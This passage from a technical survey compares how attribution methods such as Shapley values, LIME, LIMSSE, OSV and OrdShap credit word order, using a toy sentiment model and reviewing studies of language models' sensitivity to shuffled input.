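Here $G$ is the set of all reorderings and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Some sets in their experiments have far more than $10^{32}$ members, so for those they averaged over a random sample. Their text model was a bag-of-words network, which uses the words of a film review but not their order. They ran similar tests on other kinds of data, such as heart recordings shifted in time.

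Several methods scored below 1 on models that were exactly invariant, usually because of the baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that common gradient and perturbation methods are equivariant if reordering leaves the baseline unchanged. Reordering doesn't change a row of identical mask tokens, but it generally does change a random example. Gradient SHAP, which is related to integrated gradients, had this problem because it uses random baselines.

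Attribution scores can depend on the order of the inputs even when the model's output does not. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, with baseline (0, 1). Integrated gradients gives the scores (1, 1) for the input (1, 2) and (2, 0) for the input (2, 1). The item with value 2 therefore gets a score of 1 in second place and 2 in first, though the sum is the same in either order.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also tested image classifiers that were only nearly invariant, and many explanation methods scored much lower on them. During training, one model's outputs stayed almost invariant while its gradients lost their equivariance. They warn against assuming that output invariance and gradient equivariance decline together.

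The gradients may well be accurate in such cases. A term such as $0.001\sin(1000u)$, where $u$ depends on the arrangement, never moves the output by more than 0.001, but its slope can reach 1. Two arrangements can therefore have nearly equal outputs but very different gradients. Language models are rarely exactly order-blind, so for them a low equivariance score is weak evidence against a method.

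A model may also be sensitive to word order even if it gives the same output for a sentence and one reordering of it. The toy model gives 0 for both "good bad not" and "bad good not", but +4 for "not bad good". An explanation's scores should sometimes change even when the output does not. "Not good not bad" and "good bad not not" both score 0. In the first, "not" turns "good" into −2 and "bad" into +2, while in the second "good" contributes +2 and "bad" −2, and neither "not" has any effect. An explanation that gave each word the same score in both sentences would therefore be wrong.

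A model's architecture sometimes guarantees that it ignores word order, as with a transformer that has no positional encoding or mask and averages its vectors at the end. Otherwise, testing a sample of reorderings can show that a model depends on order, but can't prove that it doesn't.

### Shapley values on the toy model and its twin

For "not good", the Shapley calculation gave "not" −2 and "good" 0. For "good not", the toy model's output is +2 with "good" alone, 0 with "not" alone and +2 with both. Adding "good" raises the output by 2 with or without "not", and adding "not" never changes it, so the Shapley values are +2 for "good" and 0 for "not".

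The twin outputs −2 for "good not". "Good" therefore changes the output by +2 if it is added first and by −2 if it is added second, an average of 0. "Not" changes the output by 0 if it is added first and by −4 if it is added second, an average of −2.

| Model and input | Score of "not" | Score of "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, "not good" | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Toy model, "good not" | 0 | +2 | +2 |
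| Twin, "not good" | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Twin, "good not" | −2 | 0 | −2 |

So ordinary Shapley values respond to word order. When the words are reordered, the values change for the toy model and move with the words for the twin. The equivariance measure, which counts the original as one of the two arrangements, is 1 for the twin and 0.5 for the toy model. The 0.5 doesn't indicate a flaw in the method, because the toy model's scores should change.

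But the two explanations of "not good" are identical, and more computation would not separate them. The Shapley calculation for this sentence runs each model on four inputs: the empty one, "not", "good" and "not good". The two models give the same outputs on all four, so any method that uses only these outputs must give both models the same explanation. The case for order attribution is that these scores cannot show whether the −2 depends on "not" coming before "good".

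The same thing happens with trained networks. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, trained three sets of networks to detect repeated symbols in sequences of eight. The first set had to detect a repeat at the start, the second a repeat in any two neighbouring places, and the third a repeat anywhere. A sequence such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 satisfies all three rules. On such sequences, ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three sets, giving equal credit to the first two symbols and none to the rest.

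Ordinary scores can also all be zero when the order is decisive. In an example from *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025), a hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. A sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves (worthless without a left one) is worth 0, and so is every subset in that order. Every Shapley value is therefore 0, although the same items would be worth 9 if the bag came first.

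### Would comparing explanations be enough?

Ordinary attribution methods can be used to study word order. Explaining "good not" as well as "not good" is enough to distinguish the two models in the table, without a new kind of score. The outputs alone would also be enough, since one model gives +2 for "good not" and the other gives −2.

Longer sentences make this difficult, because ten different words have 3,628,800 arrangements. The user has to choose which ones to try, and an unlucky choice, like "bad good not" for "good bad not", reveals nothing. The user then has to work out from many explanations how much of the model's output for the original sentence was due to word order, and which words had to be where.

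Any systematic answer is a form of order attribution. Hill and colleagues, for example, measure the importance of the word itself by averaging its Shapley value over all arrangements. In the toy model, the averages are −1 for "not" and +1 for "good", which sum to 0, so the whole output of −2 for "not good" is left to the arrangement. The twin's averages are −2 and 0, so nothing is left to the arrangement because they already sum to the output.

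Order attribution needs reordered sentences because the original alone doesn't show how a model uses word order. It therefore shares the main weakness of reordering, which is that scrambled sentences may be unlike anything in the training data. Lu and Datta accept this deliberately because they want to learn how the model encodes order, including on inputs it would rarely receive. Order attribution adds a fixed rule, such as OSV or OrdShap, for choosing the arrangements and summing up the results.

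### What LIME keeps of the order

LIME keeps word order in the samples it gives to the model but drops it from the formula it fits to the model's outputs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the default procedure. For a review with $d$ different words, LIME draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, picks $s$ of the words at random and deletes them. It does this 5,000 times. The remaining words stay in their original order, so a classifier that uses order can still use it. In a long review, any two given words both remain in about a third of the samples, however far apart they are.

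LIME then fits a linear formula,

$$f(\text{sample}) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 if not. Nothing in $z$ records where a word stands or what comes before it. The weight of a sample in the fit depends only on how many different words LIME deleted. If order affected the outputs, the fit has to express that effect through the coefficients for presence.

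Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for those values. Their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the ninth power of $d$, which is impractical for an ordinary review. But in experiments on reviews with about 30 different words, the coefficients from 5,000 samples matched the formula well.

They also proved that the explanation coefficients for $f + g$ are those for $f$ plus those for $g$. If a model only checks whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If it checks whether two words are both present, their formula gives each word about 1/2 in a long review when all samples have equal weight. For a linear model, a word's explanation coefficient is about 1.36 times its model coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are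 frequent in the review but rare elsewhere. In one review, however, the coefficient for "came" changed sign depending on the kernel width, which controls how quickly a sample loses weight as words are removed.

These proofs cover only models that take a list of TF-IDF values as input, and such models ignore order. But for one fixed review with no repeated words, knowing which words remain determines the whole sample, so even an order-sensitive model's outputs can be written as a function of which words are present.

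Suppose "not good" occurs once in a long review whose other words have no effect. The toy model and its twin both output $2z_{\text{good}} - 4z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{good}}$ on LIME's samples, so LIME gives them the same explanation. By the rules above, "good" gets $2 - 4 \times \tfrac12 = 0$ and "not" gets $-4 \times \tfrac12 = -2$, the same as their Shapley values. However, LIME's output would change if the review had "good not" instead.

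Default LIME loses more information when a word is repeated, because it deletes all copies of the word together and gives them one shared coefficient. If the long review contains "good not good", the toy model's total is 0, because the first "good" adds 2 and the second, after "not", subtracts 2. Separate scores would be +2 for the first "good", −2 for "not" and 0 for the second "good". With a shared coefficient, "good" gets +2, and a display that highlights every copy will mark the second as favourable too.

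Deleting a word also makes its neighbors adjacent. If LIME deletes "bad" from "not bad good", the model receives "not good", a pair that does not occur in the original, and outputs −2. If a placeholder replaced "bad" instead, "not" would have no effect on "good" and the output would be +2.

The method's software package, lime, has an option that addresses both problems by giving every position its own coefficient and replacing each missing word with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this option only for classifiers that use word order, which include nearly every modern language model, but it is off by default. ferret, a toolkit for explaining transformers, switches it on. The documentation of eli5, another explanation package, warns that its own default may miss a word that matters only at the beginning of a text. Scoring by position fixes this but gives noisier results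 and needs more samples. By default, eli5 also gives coefficients to pairs of neighbouring words, so the fit can at least score "not good" as a phrase.

Position-wise coefficients still measure the effect of a word at its current position, not the effect of the position itself. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a transformer that adds position vectors to its embeddings. In their version of LIME, the replacement token receives the same position vector as the word it replaces. If the two tokens also receive the same attention, the position vector's direct contribution to the output cancels in their formula, and the position can affect the score only through the size of the attention weight.

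### Sampling substrings instead of words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, replaced LIME's sampling because recurrent and convolutional networks use word order. Their method, LIMSSE (local interpretable model-agnostic substring-based explanations), never removes words from the middle of a phrase. It works as follows:

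1. Draw a length between 1 and 6 and a starting point, both at random, and cut out that run of consecutive words.
2. Run the model on this substring alone.
3. Repeat until there are 3,000 samples.
4. Fit a linear model in which $z_t$ is 1 if position $t$ lies inside the substring and 0 otherwise. The coefficient of $z_t$ is the score of the word at position $t$.

One version of LIMSSE's fit uses only the predicted class for each substring. A second uses the class probability, and a third uses the raw score before the softmax. Because every position has its own coefficient, two occurrences of "good" can get different scores. Each sample is an unbroken stretch of the original text, so LIMSSE never makes two words adjacent by deleting the words between them.

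For "not good", the possible substrings are "not", "good" and "not good", with outputs 0, +2 and −2 in the toy model. If lengths one and two are equally likely, LIMSSE's least-squares fit gives "not" −1.6 and "good" +0.4. For "good not" it gives 0 and +2, so LIMSSE responds to order too. But the twin has the same outputs on the three substrings of "not good", so it gets the same scores. Keeping phrases intact improves the samples but adds no reordered ones, so it doesn't provide order attribution.

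The short substrings also limit what LIMSSE can detect. Poerner and colleagues give the example "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope", where a model has to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. "Children" is nine words before the end, so no substring of six words contains both it and "telescope". They expected LIMSSE to be unsuitable for such long-range dependencies, and their tests confirmed this. LIME's samples often contain both words, but randomly omit some of the words that connect them grammatically.

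## How far language models themselves depend on word order

The toy sentiment model depends on word order by design, but nobody sets a trained language model's order sensitivity in advance. Researchers have to measure it before they can know whether an explanation of the model should show order effects. They usually reorder the input and check whether the output changes.

### Classifiers that kept their answers

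Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested classifiers built on BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a standard set of English language tests. For each task, they kept only examples that the classifier got right, with equal numbers from both classes, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would score 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. They also tried swapping just two nouns.

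| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does a statement follow from a passage? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is a film review favourable? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 94.3% |

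Accuracy fell to chance only on the grammar task. On the other tasks, accuracy slightly understates how sensitive the classifiers were to word order, because half of all guesses are right. For example, a classifier that had to guess on about a third of the shuffled sentences and got the rest right would still score 84%.

The classifiers could often judge a film review correctly from one word. Pham and colleagues took reviews that a RoBERTa classifier labelled correctly however the words were shuffled, and used a sentiment dictionary to look up the word with the highest LIME score in each review. If the dictionary listed the word as positive, the review was always favourable, and if it listed the word as negative, the review was unfavourable 94.4% of the time.

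For the question-answering task, 15 of the 144 attention heads paired similar words in the question and the text, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their positions. Setting these heads to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while removing 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%. This is better evidence than the attention weights alone because it measures the effect of removing the heads.

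The LIME scores barely changed after shuffling. Their average size moved by 0.036 on the grammar task but only 0.008 on four of the others. That is roughly what order response requires when a model ignores order. But Pham and colleagues computed this only for examples that kept their predicted label through five different shuffles, and an average over words can hide changes in individual scores.

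They also made the classifiers more sensitive to word order by training RoBERTa to spot sentences with two swapped words before training it on the usual task. On RTE, its accuracy on shuffled examples fell from 80.8% to 64.0%, while its accuracy on normal text rose from 72.2% to 73.2%. The architecture could use word order, but ordinary training on these tasks did little to make it do so.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Ability of Self-Attention Networks to Learn Word Order*, moved one word of a sentence to a random position and trained networks to identify both its new position and its original one. A self-attention network got both right 60.1% of the time, against 68.2% for a recurrent network. The researchers then froze the encoders of trained English–German translation systems and trained only a small output layer on the same task. This time the self-attention encoder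 did better, with 41.6% against 33.9% for the recurrent one.

Without position vectors, the self-attention network scored 0.3%. Its BLEU score, which measures how much its translations overlap with human ones, fell from 27.3 to 11.5. This drop suggests that the network used order information. Finding that information in its vectors would not by itself prove that the network used it.

### Three reasons for an unchanged answer

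A model may ignore word order because the task does not require it. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) gives the example "the chef chopped the onion", where a reader can tell who did the chopping from the meanings of the words alone. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", but only 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", where either name could come first.

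RoBERTa classifiers tested on scrambled sentences kept their answers more often when the original word order was easier to recover, though the interval for the average effect (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. Recoverability made little difference on film reviews but a large difference on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

If the original word order is recoverable, a model may also restore it before answering. There is good evidence that language models can restore the order of letters. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), the letters within every word were put in random order, and GPT-4 undid 95% of the damage, measured in edits. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that models recover the meaning of such words gradually across layers. This evidence is only indirect, because restoring the order of words is a different task.

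The model may instead rely on a shortcut, a cue that usually gives the right answer even though the task requires word order. Pham and colleagues gave a classifier a text stating that Phillips managed Apollo from 1964 to 1969. The classifier correctly labeled the text as answering a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. It gave the same label, with 99% confidence, for "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" Matching words is enough to produce both labels, and the HANS inference test is designed to detect errors of this kind.

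A flat order score, meaning one that assigns no importance to word order, is accurate in both cases. It is harmless for a film review that doesn't require word order, but for the Apollo question it indicates a weakness, because the model will fail whenever the answer depends on order.

A model that repairs word order is easily mistaken for one that ignores it. Suppose a model turns "good not" into the more usual "not good" and then applies the toy model's rule. It outputs −2 for both phrases, like the order-blind twin, so an order score computed from these outputs will be zero even though the rule still depends on which word comes first. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes something similar in trained models, whose answers can stay the same when the rules in a problem are reordered, while their internal representations differ.

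Shuffling alone cannot separate these cases. If a reordering changes the right answer, like the noun swap in the Apollo question, and the model keeps its original answer, it is relying on a shortcut. A model cannot reliably restore the order of a shuffled sentence like "Sam beats John", because either name could have come first.

### Scrambled text

Predicting a missing word depends more on word order than most GLUE tasks do. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tested two older multilingual BERT-type models, mBERT and XLM-R, on predicting one hidden word per sentence in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian.

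Shuffling all the words removed 91–98% of the models' accuracy. XLM-R's accuracy in English fell from 30.3% to 0.6%. Shuffling only the content words, such as nouns and verbs, moved 16–27% of the words but removed 42–57% of the accuracy. Swapping words with their grammatical dependents removed 46–77%.

Fully shuffling the words removed about 96% of the models' accuracy in Russian, even though Russian marks subjects and objects with case endings, which could in principle let a model identify them without word order. The models did use the endings, since replacing every word with its dictionary form removed 57% of their accuracy on unshuffled Russian, but the endings didn't make up for the lost order.

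Feldman and colleagues point out that scrambling also makes the text ill-formed, so these drops in performance are not purely an effect of order. A model may do badly on scrambled text because its training data contained very little of it. A drop shows that the model is sensitive to word order, but not that it used the original order to work out who did what to whom.

Milder changes to word order reduce accuracy much less. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, tested a modern language model on questions about research papers. Moving 5% of the tokens by at most five places lowered its accuracy from 42.53% to 42.34%. Moving half the tokens lowered it to 37.39%.

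Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, tested how well recent models can repair a scrambled order. Repairs to ordinary sentences are hard to score because the same words often have several good arrangements. The study therefore used 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. In its benchmark, OrderProbe, a model receives each of the other 23 arrangements and must give the original expression and its meaning.

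Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, restored 12–31% of the scrambled expressions when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped, and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%. People restored 46.5–88.6%, depending on the script. The models averaged 25% in simplified Chinese but under 6% in Korean, whose characters represent syllables and convey less meaning. The models often correctly explained expressions they could not restore, so a correct answer to scrambled input is weak evidence that the model repaired the order.

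Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled all the words in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Three models that had to answer immediately still scored 62–90% on competition mathematics with the shuffled reasoning, compared with 78–91% with the intact reasoning. On programming problems, shuffling lowered one model's score from 56% to 0.3% and the other two models' scores by 19 and 36 percentage points.

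Copying probably explains part of the difference, because reasoning about a mathematics problem often states the final number, which the model can repeat wherever it appears. When Chen and colleagues masked that number in unshuffled reasoning, the accuracy of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 91.3% to 73.3%, so it could still work out most answers from the remaining text.

### Reordering that keeps the text readable

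Hindi and Malayalam allow much freer word order than English, so a sentence can be reordered without ruining it. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) took 1,319 school mathematics problems in each language, grouped words that belong together, and rearranged the groups within each sentence without letting them cross punctuation or certain conjunctions.

Six multilingual models all did worse when the word order changed. On mathematics problems, when asked in Hindi to reason step by step without worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.6% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 56.6% to 25.4%. On multiple-choice science questions in Hindi, two models lost only 2 to 4 points. Many of the mathematics errors came from attaching a number to the wrong person or thing, which suggests that the models had used word order to track which number belonged to what.

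Some of the reordered questions may have lost their meaning, however. Nhayakkat and colleagues used sentence embeddings to compare them with the originals, but with one embedding model, random shuffles of the Malayalam questions scored almost as high in similarity (88.8%) as the careful reorderings (89.4%). They also had a language model rate the questions. Even a clear reordering may be rare in written text, so unfamiliarity could account for some of the loss here too.

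Moving whole statements avoids most of these problems. In the logic problems of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewording the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 points for GPT-5. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), however, clause order significantly affected the reasoning models, and shuffling improved results on one type of problem.

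Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, and attribution methods explain individual answers. When *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested the effect of adding irrelevant premises, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right.

The largest order effects come from a task in which order should not matter. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models 2,000 short items, such as sentences from film reviews, and asked which of two labels was more common. One label applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. The researchers used only items that two of the models could label correctly one at a time, and presented each set in seven arrangements.

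Two of the fifteen models rarely finished within the length limit. For the other thirteen, the gap between the best and worst arrangement ranged from 40 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 91 points, for Gemma 4 26B. Models generally did best when the majority items came first. Instructions to process every item did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the beginning, typically stopping within the first 200.

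Every item stayed intact, so ill-formed text cannot explain these gaps. An explanation that gave all 2,000 items equal weight would fit the task but not how the models behave. The researchers applied gradient times input to three of the models, and it gave lower scores to much of the middle of the list. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the scores were highest near the start, and its accuracy was 100% when the majority came first but almost zero when it came in the middle or at the end. Position bias in the method could partly explain the uneven scores, but the scores fit the model's behaviour.

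## Giving word order its own score

Ordinary Shapley values give the toy sentiment model and its order-blind twin the same explanation of "not good", because the calculation never runs either model on "good not". Two methods address this by also running the model on reordered words. Order-sensitive Shapley values (OSV), which Lu and Datta introduced in 2022, add a score for each word's position to the usual score for its presence. OrdShap, which Hill and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores each word at every position it could occupy.

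### OSV: positions as extra players

OSV splits each word into two players in the Shapley calculation, so a sentence of $n$ words becomes a game of $2n$ players. One player stands for the word's presence and the other for its being in the right place. Each player's score is again its average credit over all orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N' \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(2n-|S|-1)!}{(2n)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

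Here $N'$ is the set of all $2n$ players, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $S$ arrive before player $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the players in $S$ have arrived. OSV computes it as follows:

1. Replace each word whose presence player is missing with a mask token or a random word.
2. Keep each word whose position player has arrived in its place, and shuffle the rest among the places that remain.
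3. Run the model, and average the output over many such shuffles and replacements.

"Not good" has four players. Once one position player has been added, only one place is left for the other word, so the order can change only while both position players are missing. In that case, the input is "not good" half the time and "good not" half the time, and the toy model's average output is 0.

| Words present | At least one position fixed | No position fixed |
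|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +2 | +2 |
| both | −2 | 0 |

A position player therefore changes the output only if it arrives after both words and before the other position player. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible arrival orders and changes the output by −2, so each position scores −1/6. "Good" adds 2 in the 12 orders where it arrives before "not" and subtracts 2 in the 10 where it arrives after "not" and at least one position player, so it scores (24 − 20)/24, or +1/6. "Not" changes the output only when it arrives after "good", by −4 in 10 orders and by −2 in 2, so it scores −11/6.

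The four scores sum to −2, the model's output. The twin's output never depends on the positions, so the positions score 0 and the words keep their ordinary scores of −2 and 0. OSV can therefore distinguish the two models using a single sentence.

But the position scores are surprisingly small. Fixing the order moves the toy model's output from an average of 0 to −2, yet the positions together get only −1/3. The order matters only when both words are present, so the Shapley formula divides the effect of −2 among all four players, giving 5/12 of it to each word and 1/12 to each position. A word's OSV score therefore includes some of the effect of order, which the total for the positions leaves out.

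How the credit divides also depends on the model. Lu and Datta describe an extreme case in which the output is constant unless every word is in place, and they expect the position scores to dominate in long sentences. This is true if one word is enough once the order is right, since the positions then get $n/(n+1)$ of the credit. If every word is also necessary, the positions get only half. So a larger position total in one task than in another may reflect how many words are needed as well as how much order matters.

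The calculation above is the absolute version of OSV, in which a fixed word keeps its original position. In the relative version, the fixed words can move as long as the spacing between them stays the same. For the sequence a b c d with the first two positions fixed, the absolute version allows only a b c d and a b d c. The relative version allows six arrangements, including c a b d and c d a b.

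Under the relative version, fixing one word in "not good" no longer fixes the order, because that word can still move to the other place. The order is certain only when both position players are included. The scores become −3/2 for "not", +1/2 for "good" and −1/2 for each position, so the position scores are three times as large as under the absolute version for the same model and sentence. Lu and Datta suggest the absolute version for data with a meaningful starting point, such as time series, and the relative version for testing whether a model treats groups of words as phrases.

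### OSV on inference and agreement

HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but a model that only matches words will predict that it does. A BERT model with ordinary inference training got fewer than 20% of such cases right.

Lu and Datta compared this model with two others of the same design. One had extra training examples in which the second sentence was an inverted copy of the first, labelled as not following from it. The other had further training on examples that a simple word-counting model could not learn. The output they explained was the probability that the second sentence follows minus the probability that it does not, so a positive score counts towards "follows". The totals below are averages over the sentence patterns for which "follows" is wrong.

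| BERT model | Total for words | Total for positions | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
| Inverted sentences added | +0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Retrained on hard examples | +0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

Both changes in training reduced the influence of shared words, but only retraining on hard examples increased the influence of word order. In the pattern where two nouns swap places, this retraining almost doubled the position scores. Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for both altered models on that pattern, which would suggest that the models had improved in the same way.

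Lu and Datta inferred that the model with inverted examples had only learned to distrust shared words. They tested this by making the second sentence an exact copy of the first, so that "follows" was always correct. That model got 64% right, compared with 94% for the one retrained on hard examples. The two models had almost identical word totals, so the totals alone could not have predicted this difference.

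This is good evidence that OSV captured something that ordinary scores missed, but the claim in the paper's summary that the original BERT model uses only the words, not their order, is too strong. A total of −0.60 is substantial for an output that runs from −1 to +1. Word order moved the original model's output in the right direction, but not enough to outweigh the effect of the words.

The patterns for which "follows" is correct also complicate the ranking. For these patterns, the positions pushed all three models toward the wrong answer, with totals of −0.37 for the original, −0.09 for the model with inverted examples and −0.22 for the one retrained on hard examples. The model with inverted examples, which seemed to have learned nothing about order, had therefore changed the most. Lu and Datta suggest that overfitting may explain this.

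They also applied OSV to language models that had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. In "the surgeons that the chef admires are short", the verb must agree with "surgeons" even though "chef" is nearer. In "the surgeons that admire the chef are short", "chef" comes right before the verb. Position scores were high for both sentence types. The word "that" scored highly for its position but not for its presence, which makes sense because it marks where the inner clause begins without indicating whether the subject is singular or plural.

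For sentences of the second type, the subject's position score was higher in the absolute version than in the relative one. This suggested that the models relied on the subject's distance from the start of the sentence. Lu and Datta tested this by putting a symbol in front of each sentence, which moves every word one place along without changing the grammar. They tried 23 symbols, including the full stop and the asterisk.

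| Model | Gap, "that the chef admires" | Accuracy before and after adding a symbol | Gap, "that admire the chef" | Accuracy before and after adding a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.04 | 0.91, 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.92, 0.79 |
| BERT-Base | −0.03 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.99, 0.94 |
| BERT-Large | −0.05 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.96, 0.92 |
| RoBERTa | −0.04 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.72, 0.64 |

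The gap here is the subject's position score in the absolute version minus its score in the relative version. Every model lost more accuracy on the type of sentence with the larger gap. The oddity of the added symbols alone cannot explain this, since the same symbols did little or no harm to three of the models on the other type. But the size of the gap does not predict the size of the loss across models, since RoBERTa had a smaller gap than BERT-Base and lost more accuracy.

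Lu and Datta also used OSV to study negation in sentiment classifiers.

### OrdShap: a score for every place

OrdShap begins with ordinary Shapley values and computes them for every arrangement of the sentence. The score of word $i$ at place $\ell$ is its average Shapley value over all the arrangements that put it there:

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(n-1)!}\sum_{\sigma\,:\;i\text{ at }\ell} \phi_i(\sigma)$$

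Here $\sigma$ is an arrangement of the whole sentence and $\phi_i(\sigma)$ is the word's ordinary Shapley value in it. The result is a table with a row for each word and a column for each place. Hill and colleagues summarise each row in two numbers. Value importance is the row's average. Position importance is the slope of the row's best-fit line, which measures how much the word's score rises or falls, on average, when it moves one place later.

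A sentence of two words has only two arrangements, so for the toy model the table contains Shapley values that are already familiar:

| Word | In first place | In second place | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2 | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| "good" | +2 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

The twin's rows are −2, −2 for "not" and 0, 0 for "good", so both slopes are 0. OrdShap thus also separates the two models. The other model's slopes mean that its output is higher when "good" comes earlier and "not" comes later.

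The value importances sum to the average output over all arrangements minus the output on a fully blanked input. They do not sum to the actual prediction, so they leave out the whole −2 of "not good". The slopes do not make up the difference, because they measure change per place and sum to 0 here.

The difference can be large, as in Hill and colleagues' sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, which is worth 0 because no hat comes after the bag. A hat in place $\ell$ follows the bag in $(\ell-1)/5$ of the arrangements. In those arrangements it adds 3, which it shares equally with the bag. Its score therefore rises from 0 in first place to 1.5 in sixth, a slope of +0.3 per place. The paper calls this slope strongly negative in one sentence, which contradicts its stated payoffs. The bag's score falls from 4.5 to 0, a slope of −0.9. The value importances are 0.75 for each hat,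 2.25 for the bag and 0 for the gloves. They sum to 4.5, the average worth of an arrangement, compared with 0 for the actual sequence.

OrdShap also gives the same table for "not good" and "good not", because both sentences have the same arrangements. The sentences differ only in which entry of each row applies. Here is how the three methods score them:

| Score | Toy model, "not good" | Toy model, "good not" | Twin, either order |
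|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley value of "not" | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ordinary Shapley value of "good" | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| OSV (absolute), "not" | −11/6 | −1/6 | −2 |
| OSV (absolute), "good" | +1/6 | +11/6 | 0 |
| OSV (absolute), each position | −1/6 | +1/6 | 0 |
| OrdShap value importance, "not" | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| OrdShap value importance, "good" | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| OrdShap position importance, "not" | +2 | +2 | 0 |
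| OrdShap position importance, "good" | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Value importance is designed to exclude order, so it stays the same when the output changes from −2 to +2 and thus fails the second half of order response. A display of value importances alone would hide the reason for the prediction.

### The game theory behind value importance

In an ordinary game, the worth of a group depends only on its members. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues, 2014) discusses games in which a group's worth also depends on the order in which its members joined. For example, several universities might share the cost of a foreign expert's visit, and that cost depends on the expert's route.

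They compare two ways to extend the Shapley value to such games. Under the Nowak–Radzik value, a new player can join only at the end. In the toy model, adding "good" then changes the output by +2 if it comes first and by −2 if it follows "not", while adding "not" never changes the output. Both words score 0, even though each has an effect.

Sanchez and Bergantiños proposed the other extension in *On values for generalized characteristic functions* (1997). It averages over every order of the group before and after the player joins. Together, "not" and "good" have an average output of 0, so adding "not" to "good" lowers the average by 2, and adding "good" to "not" leaves it at 0. The scores are −1 for "not" and +1 for "good", the same as their value importances. Hill and colleagues prove that the two kinds of score always match, as long as the worth of each ordered group is averaged over the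 positions its members could take among the blanks. By a result from game theory, OrdShap's value importances are therefore the only way to divide the average output that satisfies four axioms, including that a word that never changes the output scores 0.

Equivalently, value importance is the ordinary Shapley value computed for a model that averages the original model's output over all arrangements of the input. This gives value importance a clear meaning, but the scores then explain a model that ignores order and that nobody uses.

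### Two approximations

The exact calculation covers $2^n$ subsets of the words in each of $n!$ arrangements, or about 3.7 billion combinations for ten words. Hill and colleagues offer two shortcuts. One is a sampling algorithm that fills in the whole table, one word at a time. For each word, it draws random arrangements and random subsets, measures how much the word changes the output in each, and adds the result to the entry for the word's position.

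The least-squares algorithm skips the table and estimates only the two summaries. It blanks out random subsets of the words, shuffles the input, and fits

$$f \approx f_{\text{blank}} + \sum_{i\,\in\,S}\big[\alpha_i + \beta_i\,(\ell_i - \bar\ell)\big]$$

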